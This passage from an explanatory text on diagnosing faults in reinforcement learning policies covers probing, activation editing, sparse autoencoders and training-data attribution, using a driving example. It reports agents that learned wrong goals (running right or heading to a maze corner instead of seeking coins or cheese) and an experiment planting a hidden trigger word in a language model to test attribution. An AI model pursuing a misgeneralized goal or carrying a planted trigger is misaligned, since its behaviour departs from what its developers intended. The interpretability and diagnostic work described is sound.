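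Later replications found the same fault in CoinRun. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have run into it by accident in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. The rate of accidental success in such tests may not be low, and without that baseline, a 59 per cent success rate could look like evidence that the agent was seeking the coin.

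More varied training reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The wrong collision estimate at the crossing could still come from a wrong goal. The car's policy stores no goal apart from its Q-values, so a habit of following the vehicle ahead would also appear as a collision term that is too small whenever that vehicle drove past a pedestrian. If vehicles ahead nearly always stopped for pedestrians during training, following them would have earned full reward in those scenes. The engineer therefore has to vary independently whether the lead vehicle stops and whether a pedestrian is present. If the car usually brakes for pedestrians even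 when the lead vehicle drives on, the error at step 40 is probably local. If it copies the lead vehicle in most of these scenes, it has learned to follow the vehicle ahead.

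## Examining the network's internal computation

Editing the scene at the crossing showed that the network responds to the pedestrian, but it didn't show how the network gets from the camera image to the Q-values. The signal for the pedestrian may fade in an early layer, or it may reach the last layer but have too little effect on the Q-values. To find out which, the engineer has to look at the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on for a given input.

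### Testing a guess about the network

The engineer starts by guessing a concept that the network might use, such as "a pedestrian is at the kerb". The next step is to run the network on many stored scenes, save the activations g of one layer, label each scene, and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from g. A linear probe has one list of weights w_k for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest score:

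$$\ell_k = w_k^\top g$$

The engineer then trains the same kind of probe on the raw image. If this second probe does equally well, the first probe's success reveals little about the network, because the concept was just as easy to read from the input.

Even a probe that clearly beats this baseline proves only that the information is present in the layer. Suppose a layer has two units. The second is high exactly when a pedestrian is in view, but the next layer takes input only from the first. A probe can detect pedestrians perfectly from the second unit, although that unit has no effect on what the car does.

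The last step is therefore to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. To remove a concept with direction w, the engineer subtracts the part of g that lies along w:

$$g' = g - \frac{w^\top g}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

In the crossing case, deleting the pedestrian from the scene lowered the margin by 0.6. If removing the pedestrian direction from the activations lowers it by only 0.1, that direction carries about a sixth of the effect, and the rest reaches the output by another route. The engineer should also remove a few random directions for comparison, since any large disturbance might change the margin.

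### Finding plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies the whole procedure to an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels, although its designers gave it no planning procedure or model of the game.

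Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores its plans square by square, using two concepts. The first, agent approach direction, records whether the agent will step onto a square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction. The second, box push direction, records whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. Because the correct labels depend on what the agent does later, a probe that reads them early in an episode is reading a prediction.

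The smallest probes used the 32 numbers at a single square and had 160 parameters. Larger ones used a 3 by 3 patch and had 1,440 parameters. Because most squares belong to the class "never", a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms in each class, then averages the five class scores equally. The scores below are for the second layer, averaged from the results for each class.

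| Concept | One square, activations | One square, raw input | 3 by 3 patch, activations | 3 by 3 patch, raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is weak because the raw input for a square shows only what is on it, while the network's memory for that square can hold information about the whole board. The nine-square baseline is fairer, and the probes on activations still outperform it by a large margin. These probes gain little from the extra squares, which suggests that the network stores each prediction at the square it concerns.

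A rival hypothesis, that the network stores a list of its next moves, failed the same test. If it were true, a probe on a whole layer should be able to predict the action the network will take in, say, five steps. Such probes had 10,240 parameters and did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

Drawing the probes' outputs as arrows on the board shows the plan forming. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. Sometimes two boxes' paths initially lead to the same target, and then one switches to another. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not others.

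To test whether these plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the agent's memory of the squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level using the long route.

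| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often for the agent's path, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The evidence for the box routes is strongest in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

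In another set of 200 levels, the agent always failed by pushing a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needed. It solved most of them when it was forced to stand still for a few steps first, which gave the network time to extend its plan. Even without the extra time, adding the right probe vectors made it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

### Reading the plan directly

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent with 1.29 million parameters. They changed the activations to alter a probe's output and counted how often the agent acted in line with the new output. They found that a probe can score well even when these changes have almost no influence on behaviour. In the last column, a case is a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked, because the agent tended not to follow a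 change that would have trapped a box.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Agent acted accordingly | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's own path in over 90 per cent of cases, but they used levels designed to have two workable routes and changed the stored plan at several squares at once. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels and changed the plan only at the current square, so the rest of the plan contradicted the change.

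The agent sometimes walks in circles before it pushes anything, apparently to gain computing time before a move it can't undo rather than because of a fault. During these circles, the plan that the probe reads changes 60 per cent faster than at other times.

A year later, the group found that the probes were unnecessary. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory by hand. A channel is a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number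 of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

With the plan readable in single channels, they could work out from the weights how the network builds it:

1. Some weights activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Others extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.
3. A wall produces negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
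4. Where two routes compete for a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the strongest is left.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes stayed active. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe. For the channels representing the agent's own moves, the figure was 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

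The account also predicts that the agent will sometimes take a longer route than necessary. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer short routes, but the path channels contain no measure of length. The network takes the route that connects first. That is usually the shorter one, but the researchers constructed a level in which it was the longer one.

### Redirecting a maze agent

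In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of analysis to an agent that had learned the wrong goal. Langosco's group had trained its 3.5-million-parameter network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes split, predict the agent's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

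About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels are active where the cheese is. To test them, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely action at the point where the routes diverge changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place. These channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, by encoding the cheese's location.

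Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this control by the average probability of each step along the direct path to a chosen square, which was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

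Subtracting the difference between activations with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Someone who had tried only adding the difference might have concluded that it was irrelevant.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent with no memory, starting from the network's own features instead of a list of guessed concepts. They used integrated gradients to measure how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the value estimate. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group the layer's channels into a few recurring combinations. Several of these combinations detected objects, including coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

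The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it from view, and the agent drifted into the blade's path. The researchers also looked for steps where the outcome differed sharply from the value estimate. At one such step, the estimated chance of success fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the buzzsaw feature responded to the crouching agent.

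To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues permanently edited the weights so that the same subtraction as above removed one feature's direction from the next layer's input. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Levels lost to buzzsaws | Levels lost to left-moving enemies | Levels lost to right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
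| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits had their intended effects and changed little else, though the rise in the last column may be because enemies can change direction. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them. The edited agent lost fewer, so it must still have detected many buzzsaws by other means.

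These readable features depended on varied training. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. On average, they accepted 20 per cent of the features in networks trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in networks trained on 100,000. The share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from about 63 to 99 per cent. Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis, which states that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game, and Hilton and colleagues could interpret only the object features.

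"Understanding RL Vision" calls its hypothesis that diverse training levels produce interpretable features "highly unproven". The two judges who rated the features could partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they sometimes disagreed widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Interpretable features also don't guarantee that an agent has learned the right goal, since other CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

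### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate concepts that a network spreads over many units, without knowing them in advance. It is a small extra network that converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of features z, none of them negative and most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from z. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

$$L = \lVert \hat h - h\rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z\rVert_1$$

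The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the features' values, which favours reconstructing each activation from few features.

An autoencoder with three features could learn the three directions in the earlier two-unit example: (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (−0.5, 0.87) for a van and (−0.5, −0.87) for a wet road. It would break down a reading of (−1, 0) into a van and a wet road, which nobody could tell from either unit alone. It couldn't identify all three when they occur together, because their directions cancel out and the layer loses the information.

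Research on the internal computation of reinforcement learning policies is at an early stage. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a six-layer transformer that sorts nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule, one of two possibilities, determines the correct bucket for each shape, and the agent sees only whether the game accepts each move. The two rules assign every shape to different buckets, so a good strategy is to try one rule and switch to the other if the game rejects the move. The trained agent often follows this strategy.

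For each concept, Tan and colleagues selected the features that, when active, coincided with the concept in at least 80 per cent of decisions. Together, these features covered every decision for the four bucket concepts and 78.5 per cent for the four shape concepts. One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This feature seems to mark the test of the first rule.

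The aggregate figures are less impressive than they look. Each selected feature adds its own false positives, so when any of a bucket's features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 per cent of the time. The training objective also had a third term, which trained the features to predict the agent's action scores. Because the bucket is part of the action, this term is partly responsible for the features that track it. Tan and colleagues analysed saved activations and didn't alter any features during play. Their results therefore show that the information is present, as a successful probe would, but not that the agent uses it.

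### What the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, partly because its sparsity penalty shrinks the features. If a single feature of strength 1 is present and the autoencoder gives it strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + βz, where β is the weight of the penalty. This loss is lowest at z = 1 − β/2, so with β = 0.1 the feature comes out at 0.95. The engineer can test whether such errors matter by feeding the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network. If the margin at the crossing changed from −0.4 to 0.1, the car would brake, and the features would describe a network without the fault.

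Some of the computation is also hard to label. Taufeeque and colleagues could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 Sokoban channels. In CoinRun, the named features did not account for all of the attribution, and the unexplained part was often significant in frames where the network gave extreme outputs, such as the one with the mistaken buzzsaw. The description was therefore least complete in the kind of frame that someone investigating a failure would want to explain.

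The choice of layer affects the result too. Hilton and colleagues found readable features mainly in the third of five convolutional layers. In a preliminary test on a Sokoban network without memory, Bush and colleagues' probes for box pushes were most accurate around the tenth of 24 layers, but interventions worked very well even at the first. The layer where a probe is most accurate may only hold a copy of a decision made in an earlier layer, so the engineer should compare interventions at several layers.

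### Which faults it can find, and at what cost

These methods are currently most useful for investigating faults that an engineer can already describe. They can show that a network mistook one object for another, that it tracks a particular goal location, or that it holds information without using it. Probes are poorly suited to finding unknown faults because each one tests for a concept that someone already has in mind. Edits so far have mostly removed an ability or redirected the agent, and Hilton and colleagues leave open whether editing can improve a network.

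Training a linear probe takes little compute, but labelling data, designing test levels and interpreting channels require specialist work. Hilton and colleagues also made their network easier to read by using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which isn't possible with a policy already in use.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger agents. The Sokoban and maze networks have at most a few million parameters, and their memories or channels form grids that match the game board. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid, but they expect networks without this spatial layout to need different probes. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated their main findings on four more networks, all with the same design and trained on the same game. They add that explanations of large language models have so far covered simpler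 algorithms or hold only for the prompt studied.

In the crossing example, the engineer should first run the easier tests on inputs and rewards, and examine the network's internal computation only if the choice of repair depends on it. If the pedestrian signal disappears in an early layer, the network needs to get better at detecting pedestrians. If the signal reaches the last layer intact, more pictures of pedestrians are unlikely to help, and the engineer should look at what the network learned about the consequences of driving on.

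## Tracing a decision to training experience

At the crossing, the network underestimates the collision penalty for driving on. It learned that estimate from recorded driving steps, so the engineer can ask which steps led to it. They might come from journeys in which the car followed another vehicle past a pedestrian without a collision.

The most direct measure of a record's influence is the leave-one-out effect. The engineer trains the network again without record z and measures the change in some quantity f, such as the margin:

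$$\text{influence}(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights learned from all the records and θ₋z for those learned without z.

### Why deleting a record from the log is not enough

Attribution methods for fixed datasets, such as a collection of labelled photographs, estimate this effect without retraining. They assume that removing one record leaves the others unchanged, which isn't true of an agent that collects its own data. Suppose the car learns from a near miss early in training to slow down before crossings, and so later records many journeys in which it stops for someone. If the engineer deletes the near miss but keeps those journeys, a retrained car still learns from them to slow down, and the near miss looks unimportant. To measure its full influence, the engineer would have to train a car without the near miss and let it collect its own later data.

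Even the simpler calculation, with the later data held fixed, takes a lot of computation. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, point out that an agent typically adds about one record per update, so retraining without each record in turn requires about the square of the original number of updates, or a trillion for a run of a million. They estimated that even leaving out records in groups of 5,000 would take 462 days for a simulated humanoid robot.

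Their own method, PIToD, took about one day. It assigns each group of records a random half of the network and uses only that half when training on the group. Running the other half shows roughly how the agent would act without those records. They tried this on a simulated hopping robot, using the two worst of ten training runs. Switching off the most harmful group raised the average return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of the harmful records showed the robot stumbling or falling. However, picking the best of many half-networks would give some improvement even if they differed only by chance. The method also has to be part of training from the start, so it can't explain a policy trained without it.

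### Scoring records within one round of PPO

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem manageable by analyzing one round of training at a time. In each round of PPO, the current policy collects a batch of records (2,048 in the paper's standard experiments), and the program updates the weights on that batch before collecting a new one. The data don't change within a round, so one can ask how each record contributed to that round's change in the policy.

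A record contains the state, the action, the reward, the log-probability that the policy gave the action, the critic's value estimate and the estimated advantage Â. Hu and colleagues measure its influence on one of two target functions:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\big]$$

The action target is for explaining a single decision, such as braking in a particular scene. The return target is a proxy for the expected return, which is too noisy to use directly. This proxy averages over the round's records and rises when the policy gives more probability to actions with a positive estimated advantage.

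The scoring rule comes from TracIn, a method for supervised learning. Each update moves the weights a short way along the gradients of the PPO objective L for the records in use. If a record's gradient points in a direction that also raises the target, their inner product is positive. The score adds up these products over all updates j in the round that used record i:

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

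Suppose a network has only two weights, the target is the log-probability of braking, and its gradient is (0.5, −1.0). One record has the gradient (0.4, −0.2) and another has (−0.2, 0.3). If the program uses each record once, their scores are

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + (-1.0)\times(-0.2) = +0.4, \qquad 0.5 \times (-0.2) + (-1.0)\times 0.3 = -0.4$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first record raised the log-probability of braking by roughly 0.004, and the second lowered it by about the same amount. These figures are approximate because the gradients change as the weights change.

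The crossing car has a value network rather than a PPO policy. The same product would work with the margin as the target and, for each record, the negative gradient of the value network's training loss. Hu and colleagues expect their framework to extend to other algorithms but tested it only on PPO.

### What harmful records had in common

Records with the most negative scores for the return target tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent must avoid holes in the ice, many of these records paired a move away from the goal with a positive estimate or a move towards it with a negative one. Hu and colleagues checked the estimates against averages of simulated runs from the same state and action, and found that many of the harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign and that the errors were large.

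They also traced how an agent in a highway simulator learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar scenes, with a vehicle close ahead. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise. An engineer who saved only the last few batches could miss the records that taught the agent to slow down.

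To test the scores, Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores from a single round and repeated that round's training from the same starting weights. The return usually improved, while removing a similar number of records at random usually lowered it. They then applied the filter in every round. Across six tasks, agents trained this way needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match standard training. When they trained a language model to produce less toxic text, filtering removed about half the data and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter.

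A simpler filter, which dropped records whose advantage had the wrong sign, worked about as well in FrozenLake but made training worse in a larger grid world. The influence scores can also fail, because the return target relies on the same advantage estimates, which may be wrong. In one round of the highway task, ordinary training had just made the policy worse, and filtering that round lowered the return further.

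These gains show that the scores are useful for choosing training data. The gains are weaker evidence that a score identifies the cause of a particular decision, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score of −0.4 doesn't predict how the final policy would act if the record had never existed.

### Following influence across rounds

A record's effect can reverse after the round in which the agent used it. In a spacecraft-landing task, *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found some records that appeared harmful within one round but were beneficial several rounds later, and others that showed the opposite pattern. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

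RL-IF estimates what would happen to the final policy if one use of a record were missing and training continued from there, including the collection of new data. It follows the resulting change in the weights through every later round. If d₀ is the change at the start of such a round and dⱼ the change after its update number j, then

$$d_j = A_j\, d_{j-1} + B_j\, d_0$$

The term with A is the optimisation effect. Later updates start from slightly different weights, which can shrink or enlarge the change. The term with B is the sampling effect. The slightly different policy at the start of the round collects different data. For example, if there is a single weight, the change at the start of a round is 0.10, A = 0.9 and B = 0.05, then the change after the first update is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.095. The record's score is the inner product of the final change with the target's gradient.

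To test the scores, Liu and colleagues retrained the agent 32 times without each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, while letting it collect new data. They then compared the average result for each subset with the sum of that subset's scores. The table gives the rank correlations for two simulated walking robots over two rounds of training.

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
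| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but its correlation of 0.22 is still weak. Some of the mismatch comes from chance in the retraining runs, and an engineer shouldn't treat the ranking of individual records as reliable.

The sampling effect made almost no difference here, although it distinguishes reinforcement learning from learning on a fixed dataset. It seemed to matter more in FrozenLake, where Liu and colleagues compared the scores with direct leave-one-out retraining. The scores' correlation with the retraining results was 0.69 with both effects, 0.46 with the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the advantage of the full method is uncertain. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect dominates.

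The filtering program, RINSE, uses the version that needs less computation and leaves out the sampling effect. It trains for up to five rounds, scores all the records, then returns to the start of those rounds and trains again without the most harmful records. Across six tasks, it needed 42.8 per cent fewer rollouts on average to match standard training. Scoring and retraining added 62 to 128 per cent to the computing time per round, so RINSE saved time overall in four of the tasks but not in Ant or FrozenLake.

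### Retraining without groups of trajectories

When an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, removing a record doesn't change what the others contain, so retraining measures its influence directly. Patient records are such a dataset, and a related method looks for single transitions that strongly affect an estimate of a treatment policy's value. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, remove whole groups of trajectories:

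1. A sequence model converts each trajectory, or a short piece of one, into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering program groups similar lists. The clusters often correspond to recognisable behaviour, such as falling into lava or refilling oxygen.
3. The researchers train a new policy without each cluster, keeping all other settings the same.
4. They compare the new policies' actions with the original action in the state they want to explain.
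5. They attribute the decision to the cluster whose removal changes the action most. If several tie, they choose the one whose removal alters the dataset least.

In a small grid world with 60 trajectories grouped into ten clusters, three clusters accounted for all the decisions examined. Some of the trajectories behind a decision never passed through the square where the agent made it. An engineer who searched the training log only for scenes similar to the one where the agent made the decision could therefore miss part of the cause.

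The results for the submarine game Seaquest are harder to interpret. Whichever of the eight clusters the researchers removed, the new policy chose a different action in 90 to 94 per cent of states. If removing any cluster changes nearly every action, a changed action is weak evidence that a particular cluster influenced it. Training again on the full dataset with another random seed would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

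In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work. They found partial support for three claims: that removing trajectories lowers the expected return, that clusters contain similar behaviour, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. The claim about expected return did not hold in the game Q*bert. They could not support a fourth claim, that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision, which rested on a study with ten participants.

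### Exact replay of a driving agent

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) calculates the exact effect of removing a record, for an agent that stores its Q-values in a table instead of a network. The agent drives in the CARLA driving simulator. It describes each situation with seven features that each take a limited set of values, such as its speed and the distance to an object. Five times a second, it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedal inputs.

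The researchers logged every update to the table and labelled as a bad experience any update with an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. They then replayed the log from the same initial table under three conditions:

- FULL applies every update and reproduces the trained table exactly.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes the penalty for the event.

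Training had six stages. In three of them, the conditions differed by at most two goals out of 40 test starts. The table shows the other three.

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of road | 40 of 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 of 40 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 of 40 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, an action that ended badly still receives its reward for progress and can become the preferred one. This may be why NEUTRALIZE did worse than SKIP in two stages. But the bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the updates in the full-task stage, and Irfan and colleagues did not test removing the same number of ordinary updates. Part of the fall from 33 goals to none could be due to the amount of data removed.

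To explain individual decisions, they looked at the last two seconds before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed and found 47 distinct decisions where FULL would have acted differently. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for FULL's choice. In 46 cases, removing or neutralising such a group made FULL choose the failing policy's action. The median group contained one experience.

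In one example, FULL steered left and braked instead of driving straight with the throttle on. In training episode 435, driving straight in the same state had taken the car off the road. The update from that experience lowered the Q-value of driving straight from 41.65 to 32.53, which was 6.14 below that of steering left and braking. When the researchers skipped only this update, the agent's choice changed, because driving straight then had the higher Q-value by 1.49. Removing only the penalty from the update did not change the choice, as steering left and braking still had the higher Q-value by 0.48.

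Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed a decision. However, removing ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the failing action in the same state changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so bad experiences were not always the only cause. Many choices were also so close that a small edit could easily reverse them. On one set of test drives in the full task, the median gap between the two highest Q-values was 0.009.

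In another test, a failing policy drove until the explained decision, when FULL took over. FULL reached the goal in 3 of 9 cases, but in none of them without the experiences that explained the decision. In the other six, it took over too late to stay on the road.

This exactness doesn't carry over to the network at the crossing. In a table, an update changes the entry for one state and one action, and other entries change only if their training targets depend on it. In a network, all states share the same weights, so skipping one update also changes the Q-values of unrelated scenes and the effect of every later update. Irfan and colleagues write that a network would need approximate estimates, with their own fidelity checks. Even for the table, the replay shows only the effect of editing a fixed log, whereas a car that hadn't left the road in episode 435 might have explored differently afterward.

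### Testing attribution with a planted cause

An attribution method for networks is easiest to test when the researcher already knows the cause. For such a test, released as BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal (2026) in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with another invented word, "QZXBT". The model first saw ten written examples. Reinforcement learning then strengthened this behavior through a bonus reward, given only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps and only to a random half of the responses containing "QZXBT".

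In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the responses that had received the bonus made the habit 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less frequent on three random seeds. Retraining without an equal number of other responses had no effect, so the planted bonus did cause the habit.

Nautiyal then used several methods to rank all the training responses and counted how many of the top-ranked ones had received the bonus. One control ranked responses only by the size of their gradients, regardless of the behaviour.

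| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between gradient and behaviour | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of gradient only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Without the control, the result in the first row would look like a success, at more than four times chance. Gradient size does about as well because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares four responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing if all four earn the same reward. The bonus made the rewards differ, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something rather than the responses that taught it the word. Among the early steps with any learning, every method was within about three percentage points of chance.

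Nautiyal also included a ranking modelled on Hu and colleagues' one-round approach. The ranking selected only responses from late in training, long after the bonus had stopped, so it found none of the causes.

Scoring responses individually gave unstable results. The first two rows below show how often a method ranked a response containing the word above one without it, after correcting for fluency (the probability the model assigned to the response). Without that correction, fluency alone predicted the word's presence at least as well as the gradients did.

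| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction, whole response (chance = 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size, whole response (chance = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Gradient of the planted word, compared with real responses (no match = 0) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Gradient of the planted word, compared with an artificial example (no match = 0) | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

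Direction seemed to work on seeds 1 and 2, and size on seeds 0 and 2. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is no longer distinguishable from chance. A researcher with only one run could have concluded that direction works or that size does, depending on the seed.

The third row shows the only signal that held on all three seeds. The gradient of the planted word alone matched a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses. In a whole response, the gradients of the many other words obscure this match. The match also disappeared when the target was an artificial example with the word at the start of the reply. Nautiyal calls the result a lead rather than a validated method, because the behaviour was a single word and matching its gradient doesn't yet identify the training responses that caused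 it.

### Controls for the crossing case

Some of these problems are specific to GRPO or to language models, but most of the controls require few resources and also apply to a driving policy.

| Control | What it can reveal at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Rank the training records by gradient size alone | The "influential" journeys are only those with large prediction errors |
| Rank them by how probable the logged actions were for the policy | The scores pick out typical driving rather than the cause of this decision |
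| Score records one at a time, using the gradients of all layers | Records in the same batch share a score, or the relevant weights are missing |
| Use the real camera frame from step 40 for the target | A staged picture of a pedestrian leads to different records |
| Include records from early in training | The habit formed long before the last saved batch |
| Remove an equally large random group and retrain | Any removal of that size changes the margin |
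| Repeat the retraining with several seeds | The margin varies as much without any removal |

The last two controls take the most compute, but without them the engineer can't interpret the result of removing a group. Suppose the suspect group is the 2,000 steps in which the car followed another vehicle past a pedestrian. One network retrained without them has a margin of +0.1, so the car now brakes. If five networks trained on all the data have margins between −0.7 and +0.2, the seed could explain that result. The engineer would need several networks trained without the suspect group and several trained without a random group of 2,000 steps. If the first set has margins around +0.5 and the second around −0.3, the suspect steps probably contributed to the failure.

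All of this requires the training records themselves. Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes (short codes computed from the text), so the analysis of individual responses had to use newly generated ones. During training, a developer who wants to trace a car's decisions later has to save the driving records, the order in which they are used and regular checkpoints of the weights.

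## Translating the policy into readable rules

The engineer has traced one decision at the crossing to its inputs, rewards and training data, but still doesn't know what general rule the car follows. One way to find out is to train a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pedestrian is nearer than 15 metres, and each path ends at a leaf that specifies an action.

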